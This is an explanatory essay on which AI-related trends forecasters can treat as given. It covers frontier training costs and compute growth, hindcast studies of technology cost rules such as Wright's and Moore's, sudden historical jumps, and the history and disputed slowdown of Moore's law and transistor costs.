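# Which AI trends can be taken as given: the record of Moore's law, Dennard scaling, training compute, algorithmic efficiency and data supply

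## What it means to take a trend as given

People who forecast artificial intelligence or plan around it rely on a few quantities that have grown at a fairly even pace for years: the computing power a dollar buys, the number of operations used to train the largest models, the efficiency of training methods, and the supply of text to learn from. A trend is a steady rate of change, usually a constant multiple per year. The best known is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Forecasters take a trend as given when they assume it will continue at a set rate, without modelling what drives it. Every forecast has to take something as given, and the difficulty is knowing which trends can safely be treated this way and for how long.

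The cost of training a model is a simple example. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research group Epoch AI, estimated what developers had spent on 41 frontier models. They counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten trained with the most computing power when it was released. Their main figure covers only the energy and the share of the hardware's value used up in the final training run. By that measure, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million, and the cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They concluded that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

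The calculation multiplies $40 million by 2.4 for each of the 3.8 years from March 2023 to January 2027. That is a factor of about 28, which gives $1.1 billion. Cottier and colleagues note that such a cost makes sense only if the resulting model is profitable enough, but the calculation does not include profit, chip supply or investors' patience.

The answer therefore depends on the rate of 2.4, which the data do not determine very precisely. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 2.0 to 2.9, which gives answers from $560 million to $2.3 billion. Excluding the models that Google trained on its own chips, whose costs are harder to estimate, raises the rate to about 3 and the answer to $2.6 billion. Starting in 2020 instead of 2016 raises the rate to 3.5 and the answer to $4.7 billion. The 3.5 figure is Epoch AI's, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, cites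 it alongside the older one.

The range is much wider over a longer span. By the end of 2030, the two ends of the original interval are $9 billion and $160 billion. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) projected that if spending tripled every year, training runs could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Tripling from GPT-4's $40 million gives only about $210 billion by then, so the trillion-dollar figure also depends on a starting cost much closer to a billion dollars.

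### The arithmetic of steady growth

A quantity that grows by the same multiple each year grows exponentially. On an ordinary chart, it looks almost flat for a long time and then rises steeply. Forecasters prefer a logarithmic chart, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by ten, because exponential growth appears there as a straight line whose slope shows the growth rate.

The time horizon of AI models shows why. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Understanding AI lists estimates of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On a linear chart that reaches 12 hours, GPT-4 would sit at less than a hundredth of the height and look like zero. On a logarithmic chart, the four increases, by factors of 8, 10, 4.5 and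 4, are all easy to see.

Growth rates can be expressed as a multiple per year, as orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) per year, or as a doubling time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of the computing used to train frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020. The base-ten logarithm of 5 is 0.7, so this is 0.7 OOMs a year. One doubling is 0.301 OOMs, so the doubling time is 0.301 divided by 0.7 years, or 5.2 months.

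| Multiple per year | OOMs per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 20.5 months | 7.6 times |
| 2 | 0.30 | 12 months | 32 times |
| 2.4 | 0.38 | 9.5 months | 80 times |
| 4 | 0.60 | 6 months | 1,024 times |
| 5 | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 3,125 times |
| 10 | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 100,000 times |

The rows for 4 and 5 are the ends of the range, "4-5x/year", that Epoch AI has recommended as the baseline for future growth in training compute, before any allowance for bottlenecks or speed-ups. The difference is small over one year, but over five years the upper end gives three times as much compute as the lower. Both rates are also very fast by historical standards. Epoch AI estimates that, at their peak, mobile phone adoption grew by a factor of 2 a year and human genome sequencing by a factor of 3.3, each for about seven years.

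Measuring a trend in OOMs makes it easy to split into parts, because the parts can be added instead of multiplied. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* splits up the growth in training compute, which by its figures doubled every six months, or grew 16-fold in two years. Chips improved about twofold in that time, so the remaining factor of 8, close to a tripling each year, must have come from spending. In OOMs, total growth was 1.2 and chips supplied 0.3, which leaves 0.9 for spending.

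Breaking a trend into parts also shows what happens when only some of them can continue. To forecast the electricity that a single training run will draw, Epoch AI started from compute growth of 4 to 5 times a year and divided out two factors that hold power down, more efficient chips and longer runs. Historically, that left power growing 2.2 times a year. But runs cannot keep getting longer at the old rate, and if compute growth holds regardless, power may have to grow by as much as 2.9 times a year. The largest run in 2030 would draw 4 gigawatts at the lower rate and 16 at the higher. Epoch AI also allows that the limit on run length could slow compute growth instead. A forecaster who takes compute growth as given is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that power growth will speed up.

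A growth rate can also change while the trend still looks straight on a logarithmic chart. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, plotted the combined revenue of leading AI companies on such a chart and got a line that looks pretty straight. But revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at about 10, so as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, combined growth could speed up without either company growing faster.

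### How developers train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, developers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average, and have the model repeatedly predict the next token. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that came next in the text more probable. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and regards most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence.

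Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen, so lower is better. More exactly, it is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. A model that gave every correct token a one-in-four chance would have a loss of about 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. Its perplexity would be 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so researchers also report it as log-perplexity.

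The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing software, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss measures only the raw pretrained model, before reinforcement learning has taught it to solve science problems or write code. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

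Both stages consist of vast amounts of simple arithmetic. A single floating-point operation, such as one multiplication, is called a FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have taken more than 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, to train.

Chips and spending together determine how much compute a developer has. The developer can increase it by buying chips that do more per dollar, buying more chips, or running them for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the growing quantity of hardware has probably mattered most since 2018. How much a model can learn also depends on the volume and quality of its data, since a well-chosen set of text can be as useful as a larger one.

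Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and it improves when researchers have ideas and the compute to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling the compute while the labour stays the same then speeds up progress by 37%. The exponents are one modeller's choice, but it is hard to dispute that progress depends on research compute. Forecasters therefore cannot safely treat efficiency and spending as separate trends, because a company that cuts its computing budget runs fewer experiments as well as smaller training runs.

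### Five kinds of trend break

A trend break is a lasting change in a trend's rate, up or down, larger than its past scatter would explain. It can take any of five forms:

- Growth stops, as Epoch AI expects the length of training runs to stop growing around 2027, because a run of more than about nine months is a poor use of money.
- Growth slows, as when the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter went from growing about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold since 2024.
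- Growth speeds up, as in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which by the estimate of Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the years before.
- Two trends that moved together come apart, as when xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model and, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, got something not markedly better than smaller rivals.
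- The quantity measured stops standing for the thing people care about, as when the cost of a final training run no longer indicates what it costs to develop a model.

A forecast can be exactly right and still mislead if the quantity it predicts is a poor proxy for the one that matters. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs for its released models. An exact forecast of the cost of those runs would have left out about nine-tenths of the spending.

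A bent line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because it can bend towards the points, so a better fit alone does not distinguish a break in a trend from ordinary scatter. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tests curves on data that was not used to fit them. It fits eight candidate curves to the early part of a series, checks their predictions against later results, then adds one more observation and repeats. Each round is a hindcast, a forecast made from only the data available at a past date and then scored against what followed.

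On three of four measures of AI capability, the best predictor was two separate lines, one for reasoning models (those that work through a problem at length before answering) and one for other models. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test established that progress had sped up but not by how much. The fourth measure, a set of coding problems with only five attempts allowed, showed no acceleration, but it had just a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily have gone undetected. The three measures that did show acceleration draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

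### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast that relied on a trend, whether in transistors or training data, requires five facts: who made it, what they predicted, what period it covered, what happened, and whether anyone expected the trend to break. The period matters because nearly every trend ends eventually, and a rate that held for the ten years a forecast needed served its purpose even if it failed in the eleventh. Earlier warnings matter because a break that informed people expected is a different sort of failure from one that surprised everybody.

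In May 2024, Cottier and colleagues extrapolated from a March 2023 base to predict a billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027, so the forecast can soon be checked. For a while it looked too cautious. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million to train, when growth of 2.4 times a year implied about $300 million by that date. The highest publicly known cost then stopped rising. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database. By July 2026 that cost had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, while the forecast implied about eighteenfold. The tenfold rise equals growth of 2.0 times a year, at the bottom of the forecast's original interval for annual growth.

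That is a shortfall, though not yet a clear break. The database has cost estimates for only some models, and a company may already have completed a more expensive run whose cost outsiders can't estimate. Cottier and colleagues did record a dissenting forecast, but it was that costs would rise faster than the trend. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a single run would cost close to a billion dollars as early as 2024. In August 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?* still projected runs costing more than a billion dollars by 2027, based on the same trend.

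## How well simple extrapolation has worked across many technologies

A single forecast, such as the billion-dollar training run, can be right or wrong by luck. Researchers need many forecasts to judge extrapolation as a method, and the easiest way to get them is to run hindcasts from many past dates on the cost records of many technologies.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six forecasting rules from the earlier literature using data on 62 technologies, from transistors to aluminium and beer. The data for each technology covered between 10 and 39 years of annual production and inflation-adjusted unit cost. They collected 37,745 forecast errors.

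### Moore's rule and Wright's rule

The two simplest rules did well. Moore's rule, a generalisation of Moore's law, is that cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = B × e^(−at)

Here t is time in years, a is the rate of decline and B is a constant. Nothing but the calendar matters. Wright's rule goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. It makes cost fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the number of units ever made, doubles:

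cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production and w measures how strongly cost responds to it. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

Wright's rule made the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's close behind. With either rule, the typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. A rule that made cost depend on both time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

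The two rules perform very similarly even though they imply different reasons for falling costs. The economist Devendra Sahal explained the similarity in 1979. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, then a cost that falls steadily with production also falls steadily with time, and w equals a divided by g. Production did grow roughly exponentially in nearly all 62 records.

For solar panels, the rate of cost decline calculated from production growth closely matches the rate measured directly against time. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) put the experience exponent w at 0.38, which means that each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by 23%. Cumulative production grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.318 a year, doubling about every 2.2 years. Multiplying 0.38 by 0.318 gives a logarithmic cost decline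 of 0.121 a year, or about 11%. The decline measured directly against time was also 0.121.

Cumulative production is also very smooth, because a running total evens out good and bad years. As a result, the rules rarely give different forecasts. In their hindcasts on 51 technologies, Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's rule the true future production figures, which no real forecaster would have, and it was still only slightly more accurate than Moore's rule.

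The two rules give different forecasts when production growth speeds up or slows down. If solar production grew half as fast, costs would still fall by 11% a year (70% over a decade) under Moore's rule, but by only 6% a year (45% over a decade) under Wright's rule. Using a trend as a fixed input means relying on Moore's rule, and so assuming that whatever drives the trend, whether factory output or research spending, will keep growing as before.

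The Second World War provides one of the few tests of whether costs depend more on production or on time. The United States went from having the world's 18th largest military to making two-thirds of the equipment used by both sides, then cut production sharply when the war ended. The government ordered tanks because it needed them, not because they had become cheaper, so production was driving cost rather than the reverse. A study of these wartime records, described in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022), attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to production and half to a general trend over time. If that split holds elsewhere, a fall in investment slows the decline in costs but does not stop it.

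A practical drawback of Wright's rule is that the forecaster must first forecast production. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) applies the rule to space launch. If the payload sent to orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year, its average growth rate since 2010, the cost of launching a kilogram falls from about $3,800 to $1,600 by the end of the decade and $300 in 2040. The choice of 2010 matters because a statistical test showed that costs began falling faster with experience around then, so the study also tries growth rates averaged over 10 and 30 years.

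### How error grows with the horizon

A forecast is much more useful with a margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out what that margin should be if technologies follow a particular kind of random process. They model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the log cost y changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n. Shocks accumulate, so a bad year for solar panels, for instance, shifts the whole future price path upwards, and the price has no tendency to return to the old trend line.

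The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, also estimated from the record, the expected squared error in the log cost is:

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the last bracket, τ, comes from unavoidable future shocks. The second, τ²/m, comes from estimating the drift from a limited record. A small error in the estimated yearly rate repeats every year, so its contribution to the squared error grows with the square of the horizon. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back, and beyond that point the error in the estimated rate contributes more than future shocks do. The fraction in front corrects for K also being an estimate, and it is close to 1 for long records.

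Farmer and Lafond found a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15 for solar modules. With those values and a ten-year record, meaning ten yearly changes, the bracket for a forecast five years ahead is 5 + 25/10, or 7.5. Multiplying by 9/7 gives 9.6, whose square root is 3.1, and multiplying that by 0.15 gives a typical log error of 0.47, or a factor of 1.6. Fifteen years ahead, the bracket is 15 + 225/10, or 37.5, and the same steps give a log error of 1.04, or a factor of 2.8. For something that costs $1 today, the central forecast is 61 cents in five years, with a typical range of 38 to 97 cents, and 22 cents in fifteen years, with a range of 8 to 63 cents.

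| Length of record | Typical error five years ahead | Typical error fifteen years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 yearly changes | factor of 1.6 | factor of 2.8 |
| 30 yearly changes | factor of 1.5 | factor of 2.1 |
| Unlimited | factor of 1.4 | factor of 1.8 |

The range is lopsided in money, since 63 cents is 41 cents above 22 and 8 cents is only 14 below it. This is why Alberth (2007), in an earlier test of Wright's rule, found little bias when he measured errors in logarithms but a tendency to overestimate savings when he measured them in money.

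Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with 6,391 hindcasts on 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each using only the five preceding yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted. But the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula gives, because years of faster or slower improvement tend to cluster. Allowing for this raises the errors in the ten-year example to factors of roughly 1.8 and 4.

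Longer records also gave better forecasts on average, up to 16 yearly changes, the most that could be tested with a reasonable number of technologies. A forecast of the cost of training runs could use the growth rate since 2016, which is 2.4 times a year, or the rate since 2020, which is 3.5 times a year. A forecaster who prefers the later starting date therefore needs some evidence that the rate really changed, beyond the fact that recent growth has been faster.

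Faster trends are also noisier. Across the 53 technologies, yearly scatter rose almost in proportion to the rate of improvement. The cost of DRAM, the main memory chips in computers, fell by about 36% a year, with a yearly scatter (K) of 0.38. A forecast based on ten years of such data would typically be off by a factor of 3 after five years and 14 after fifteen. The trend implies that memory would be about 850 times cheaper after fifteen years, so there would be little doubt that the cost would fall. But a plan that needed to know the cost to within a factor of two could not rely on the forecast.

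### The technologies missing from the tests

A test that uses only long price records may make trends look more dependable than they are, because a product usually has to succeed before anyone tracks its price for decades. Nagy and colleagues used all the data they could find that covered at least ten years without a gap. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen.

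They removed those 13 because their question was how predictable improving technologies are. They note that several of the remaining records contain breaks in trend, and that the measured errors already include the effect of these breaks. The breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. When they discarded half the technologies at random and repeated the test, the pattern of errors stayed the same.

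That last check shows that the result does not depend on a handful of technologies, but it does not address selection bias, because a random half of a selected group is just as selected. They also used each technology's complete record, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to hide, to judge whether it was improving and so belonged among the 53. A forecaster in the past would not have known which trends were going to fail, and would have made some bad forecasts that the test leaves out. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their own data, which overlaps heavily with the earlier set, probably has "a strong sample bias", and say they know of no representative database to use instead.

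The 53 technologies are also less varied than a reader might assume. Thirty-nine are chemicals or metals, and only four are electronic hardware. Many of the chemical records stop around 1972 because they come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published that year. The data therefore largely leave out the oil shocks of the 1970s, which would have been a hard test of extrapolation for products made from oil.

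Way and colleagues give the best answer to the objection by claiming only that the minority of technologies that do improve tend to keep improving at a similar rate for a long time. Most technologies do not get cheaper after adjusting for inflation. In price data for American manufactured goods from 1958 to 2011, the typical inflation-adjusted change was close to zero. If they are right, the hindcasts support extrapolating a trend that has already run for a decade or so, but don't help in picking which new technology will start one. Even within the selected group, progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

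### Sudden jumps

The random-walk model assumes that yearly shocks are of ordinary size, but some technologies have leapt ahead in a single step. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for historical cases to judge whether AI might do the same. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equalled.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported results for 37 trends. Ten events each clearly brought more than a century's progress at once, and five more each brought between ten and a hundred years' worth. AI Impacts (2015), on a page that it updated until 2021, counts 53 other events with smaller or less certain jumps. One of the largest jumps overall came from the first nuclear weapons, which Grace (2015) estimated represented about 6,000 years of earlier progress in explosives. Another came from the first transatlantic telegraph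 cable, in 1858, which was worth 2,085 years of progress in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean, according to the collection *AI Impacts: Historic trends in technological progress*.

The project found ten large jumps in 37 trends, but the share of all technology trends that contain one is probably much lower than one in four. Discover magazine reported that the project offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples of abrupt change, so people sent in trends because they contained jumps. Jumps also cluster, and messages across the Atlantic had at least three of more than a thousand years each. The true share can't be estimated from the survey, but the survey does show that very large jumps happen, so a forecaster who gives them no probability is making a mistake.

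Measuring jumps in years also makes them look larger on slow trends. If a technology improves by 2% a year, a sevenfold jump equals a century of progress. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so the same jump would equal only 15 months of growth. Ten years of growth at that rate would multiply compute by nearly ten million. A jump too small to appear on AI Impacts' list could therefore still move an AI trend far from its previous path.

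A technology may jump to a higher level and then keep improving at its old rate, so a jump doesn't always break the trend. In such cases, a forecaster who restarts the line from the new level loses little accuracy. But after a lasting change in the rate, a forecast based on the old rate gets worse every year.

### Trend lines and models of the mechanism

Forecasters who take an outside view set aside the details of a case and assume it will turn out like similar cases. Those who take an inside view look at how the thing works, what drives the change and what could stop it. Extending a trend line is an outside view, and an engineer's estimate of how small a transistor can get is an inside view.

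Solar power is the best-known case in which simple extrapolation did better than detailed models. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, from nine teams with detailed models of the energy system and the economy. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. The actual decline was 15% a year. At the average projected rate, a system that cost $1 in 2010 would have cost 77 cents in 2020, but the actual cost fell to about 20 cents. Extrapolating solar's long-run decline of about 10% a year would have given 35 cents, which is still too high but much closer.

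The modelling teams presented these figures as projections under assumed policies, not as forecasts, but governments used models of this kind to guide climate policy. Many of the models included Wright's rule, but their builders added limits, such as a minimum cost for solar, partly because without limits the models would have switched to solar implausibly fast. Modellers rarely gave evidence for the minimum they chose, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it. Wright's rule was a reasonable mechanism to use, and the projections failed because of the guesses about where the decline in costs would stop.

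Experts have also erred in the other direction. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. In both cases, looking at the past record would have helped.

An inside view is more useful when it identifies a part of the system that cannot keep improving. Coal makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and its price has shown no long-term decline in 150 years. However cheap power stations become, the total cost cannot fall by more than 60% unless they burn less coal per unit of electricity, which they have limited room to do. A trend line fitted to the years when power stations were getting cheaper would have missed this limit. Similarly, chip engineers understood the physical problem that stalled clock speeds in 2004 well before it showed up in the trend.

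It is much harder to predict when a limit will start to slow a trend. Sales of a successful technology usually follow an S-curve, growing exponentially and eventually levelling off. Baumgärtner (2025), in *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, re-examined models that claimed to detect this levelling off in solar and wind power, and found that many of their results failed proper statistical tests. But when he forecast each component of wind power's cost separately, he concluded that the overall cost might soon reach its floor.

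Baumgärtner recommends statistical extrapolation for well-defined quantities with a long enough record and considers it unsuitable for others. By that standard, it is well suited to the price of computing power but poorly suited to the general capability of AI models, because researchers keep changing how they measure capability.

Training compute is a less certain case. It is well defined, but the large hindcasting studies tested unit costs, while training compute is a quantity that companies decide to buy, which makes it more like production. Farmer and Lafond thought production was more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth, and noted that a forecast of nuclear power made in 1980 using only production data would have been far too optimistic. The error margins from the hindcasts therefore apply more directly to the price of computing than to the amount AI companies will buy.

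## Moore's law: a trend that outlived most predictions of its end, but changed its meaning

The price of computing has fallen for sixty years largely because chipmakers kept fitting more transistors onto each chip. That trend, usually called Moore's law, is the usual example of an exponential that forecasters could rely on, and it outlasted most predictions of its end. But people have used the name for trends in at least four quantities. Those trends broke down at different times, so a plan that relied on one could fail while another still held.

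### Moore's two predictions

In 1965, Gordon Moore ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on one piece of silicon. These circuits cost more than the same components wired together by hand, and few customers outside the American military and space programmes wanted them. When *Electronics* magazine asked for a ten-year forecast, Moore argued in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that integration would become the cheaper option.

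Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them. But a larger circuit is also more likely to contain a defect that ruins the whole chip. At any time, the cost per component is therefore lowest at some particular number of components. In 1965, Moore put that number at about 50. It had roughly doubled every year, and he extended that rate for ten more years to reach 65,000 components in 1975. He started from a single transistor that Fairchild had introduced in 1959, and doubling one component every year for 16 years gives 65,536.

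The prediction rested on only a handful of products from one company over six years. Moore (2006) wrote in *Moore's Law at 40* that he never expected the extrapolation to be very precise, but it came close. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, by 1975 Intel, which Moore had co-founded, was preparing memory chips with some 32,000 components. That was half the predicted number, which at yearly doubling is a delay of only one year. The number of components had grown by an average factor of about 1.86 a year instead of 2.

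Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, lowered his forecast of the growth rate and split the growth in components per chip since 1959 into its sources. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines fitted 32 times as many components into each unit of area, which together gave a factor of 640. Total growth was about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called device and circuit cleverness, mostly the removal of wasted space between components.

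Moore thought that clever chip design had few gains left, at most another factor of four, because Intel's newest memory chips, charge-coupled devices (CCDs), had hardly any empty space left to remove. Cleverness accounted for 6.6 of the 16 doublings since 1959. The other 9.4, spread over 16 years, come to one every 1.7 years. Moore recalls that he rounded the contribution of cleverness up to half for simplicity, which left eight doublings in 16 years, or one every two years.

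Moore got the timing of the slowdown wrong. He expected the new CCD memories to sustain yearly doubling for about another five years, but stray radiation from their own packaging erased stored bits, which made them unusable as memory, and the slowdown came at once. A forecast that assumes five years of yearly doubling when the real doubling time is two years ends up 5.7 times too high, and it stays too high by that factor even if the later rate is exactly right.

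Even so, splitting the trend into parts worked far better than extending it. Extending the 1965 rate for a second decade would have overestimated the number of components on a chip in 1985 by a factor of about 32. The two-year doubling rate lasted for roughly four decades.

### Speed, transistor count and density

The version of the law in which computers become twice as fast every 18 months came from Moore's Intel colleague Dave House, according to Moore's own account, cited in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*. House combined a two-year doubling of transistors with the fact that each transistor was also getting faster. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, found that Intel's desktop processors improved by about 58% a year from 1995 to 2000 on standard single-task tests, close to the 59% a year needed to double every 18 months. The rate then fell to about 33% a year until 2004 and 17%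 from 2005 to 2016. At 17% a year, speed takes more than four years to double. Growth slowed mainly because chipmakers could no longer raise clock speeds without overheating the chip.

The number of transistors on a chip kept growing for longer. An Intel Pentium of 1995 had nearly 5 million transistors and the largest processors of 2010 had more than a billion, a doubling about every two years (Laws 2015, in *Moore's Law@50*). A 2015 graphics chip from Nvidia, now the main supplier of AI chips, had more than nine billion.

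After that, the rate depends on what counts as a chip. Nvidia's Blackwell, announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon joined in one package. Transistor counts have doubled every two years since 2015 if the whole package counts as one chip, and every two and a half years if each piece of silicon does. Moore suggested in 1965 that building large systems out of smaller, separately packaged parts might prove cheaper, which is some reason to count the whole package. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said in late 2023 that doubling now took closer to three years. At that rate, the number of transistors multiplies by 10 in a decade, compared with 32 if it doubles every two years.

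How fast density, the number of transistors per unit of area, rises depends on how often manufacturers introduce a new generation of production technology and how much each generation shrinks the parts. A traditional generation cut the smallest dimensions by 30%, which roughly halved the area of each transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Flamm found that new generations arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s and then every two years until 2014. Intel's next generation took at least four years.

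The gain in density from each generation has also shrunk. Intel's figures for 2002 to 2012 imply that density rose about 1.6-fold per generation, not twofold. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of chips for Nvidia and Apple, achieved a similar gain of about 56% in one version of its 3-nanometre process. For the 2-nanometre process that followed, TSMC announced a gain of just over 15%, according to *IEDM 2025* (Jones, 2025). At that rate, density would take five generations to double.

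These percentages depend on the circuits being compared, because some parts of a chip have almost stopped shrinking. The memory cells in TSMC's relaxed 3-nanometre process are the same size as those in its 5-nanometre process. Generation names don't show how much circuits have shrunk either, since they stopped matching any physical dimension about two decades ago. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* gives estimates of 313 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's 2-nanometre logic circuits and 231 million for Samsung's, a difference of more than a third despite the shared name.

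### The disputed end of cheaper transistors

For Moore, the law was "really about economics", and cost per transistor is also what matters most to anyone forecasting the price of computing. It is the product of two quantities:

cost per transistor = cost of processed silicon per unit of area × area per transistor

If the cost per unit area of silicon stays constant while the area per transistor halves every three years, the cost of a transistor falls by 21% a year. If the area halves every two years, it falls by 29% a year.

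IEEE Spectrum explains why the cost of processed silicon stayed nearly constant for decades. The share of chips that worked rose from around 20% in the 1970s to between 80% and 90%. Manufacturers also made more chips in each pass by moving to larger wafers, the silicon discs from which they cut chips. The machines that print the circuits became 100 times as expensive over 35 years, but also 100 times as fast.

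Those offsets weakened after 2002, when the industry last moved to a larger wafer. It planned another increase for about 2012 but never made it. By 2015 the cost of silicon per unit of area had been rising by about 10% a year for a decade. The area of a transistor was still falling by about 25% a year, so the cost per transistor was falling by about 17% a year.

Intel's cost index ought to be the best primary evidence on what happened next, because the company both designed and manufactured its chips, but the versions it showed at investor meetings in 2012 and 2015 give different histories. Flamm digitised the charts from both meetings and calculated how fast the cost of a transistor had fallen between generations.

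| Generations | Yearly fall, 2012 version | Yearly fall, 2015 version |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 65 nm (2004–2006) | 30% | 16% |
| 65 to 45 nm (2006–2007) | 28% | 18% |
| 45 to 32 nm (2007–2010) | 18% | 14% |
| 32 to 22 nm (2010–2012) | 18% | 13% |
| 22 to 14 nm (2012–2014) | not yet known | 19% |

In the 2012 version, progress slowed sharply after 2007. The 2015 version shows slower progress throughout and a faster fall at the end, which suited Intel's argument that Moore's law was alive. Flamm thinks Intel had probably switched from measuring finished chips to using a theoretical area per transistor, which leaves out the extra space that wiring needs. If so, the later figures can't show whether transistors were still getting cheaper at the old rate.

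Companies that paid others to make their chips were more pessimistic. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom all complained publicly that costs were falling more slowly or had stopped falling around the 20-nanometre generation. Nvidia and AMD skipped that generation for graphics chips and stayed with 28 nanometres for five years. In 2014 Zvi Or-Bach, head of the chip technology company MonolithIC 3D, said that transistor costs had stopped falling at 28 nanometres. He later reported that Milind Shah of Google had reached the same conclusion at a 2023 engineering conference, finding costs flat from one generation to the next. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* described Shah's analysis as showing that costs had risen since 2012.

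Or-Bach's company develops three-dimensional chips, an alternative to shrinking transistors, so he had a commercial interest in the answer. In addition, the early charts of rising cost all went back to a single consultancy report, as Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM pointed out in a talk summarised by the design-software company Cadence. The report's figures came from a model because the manufacturers kept their costs secret.

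Market prices are a better check because the statistical agencies that collected them had no stake in the argument. Flamm found that the dollar price of Korean DRAM exports fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose by 2% a year until 2016. The yearly fall in export prices for flash memory, used in phones and memory sticks, slowed from 27% to 13%. The official American price index for microprocessors fell by almost 50% a year around the turn of the century, but by 3% a year from 2011 to 2015. Such a large slowdown in several products at once is hard to explain if manufacturing costs were still falling by 20% or 30% a year, although prices can also stop falling because suppliers face less competition.

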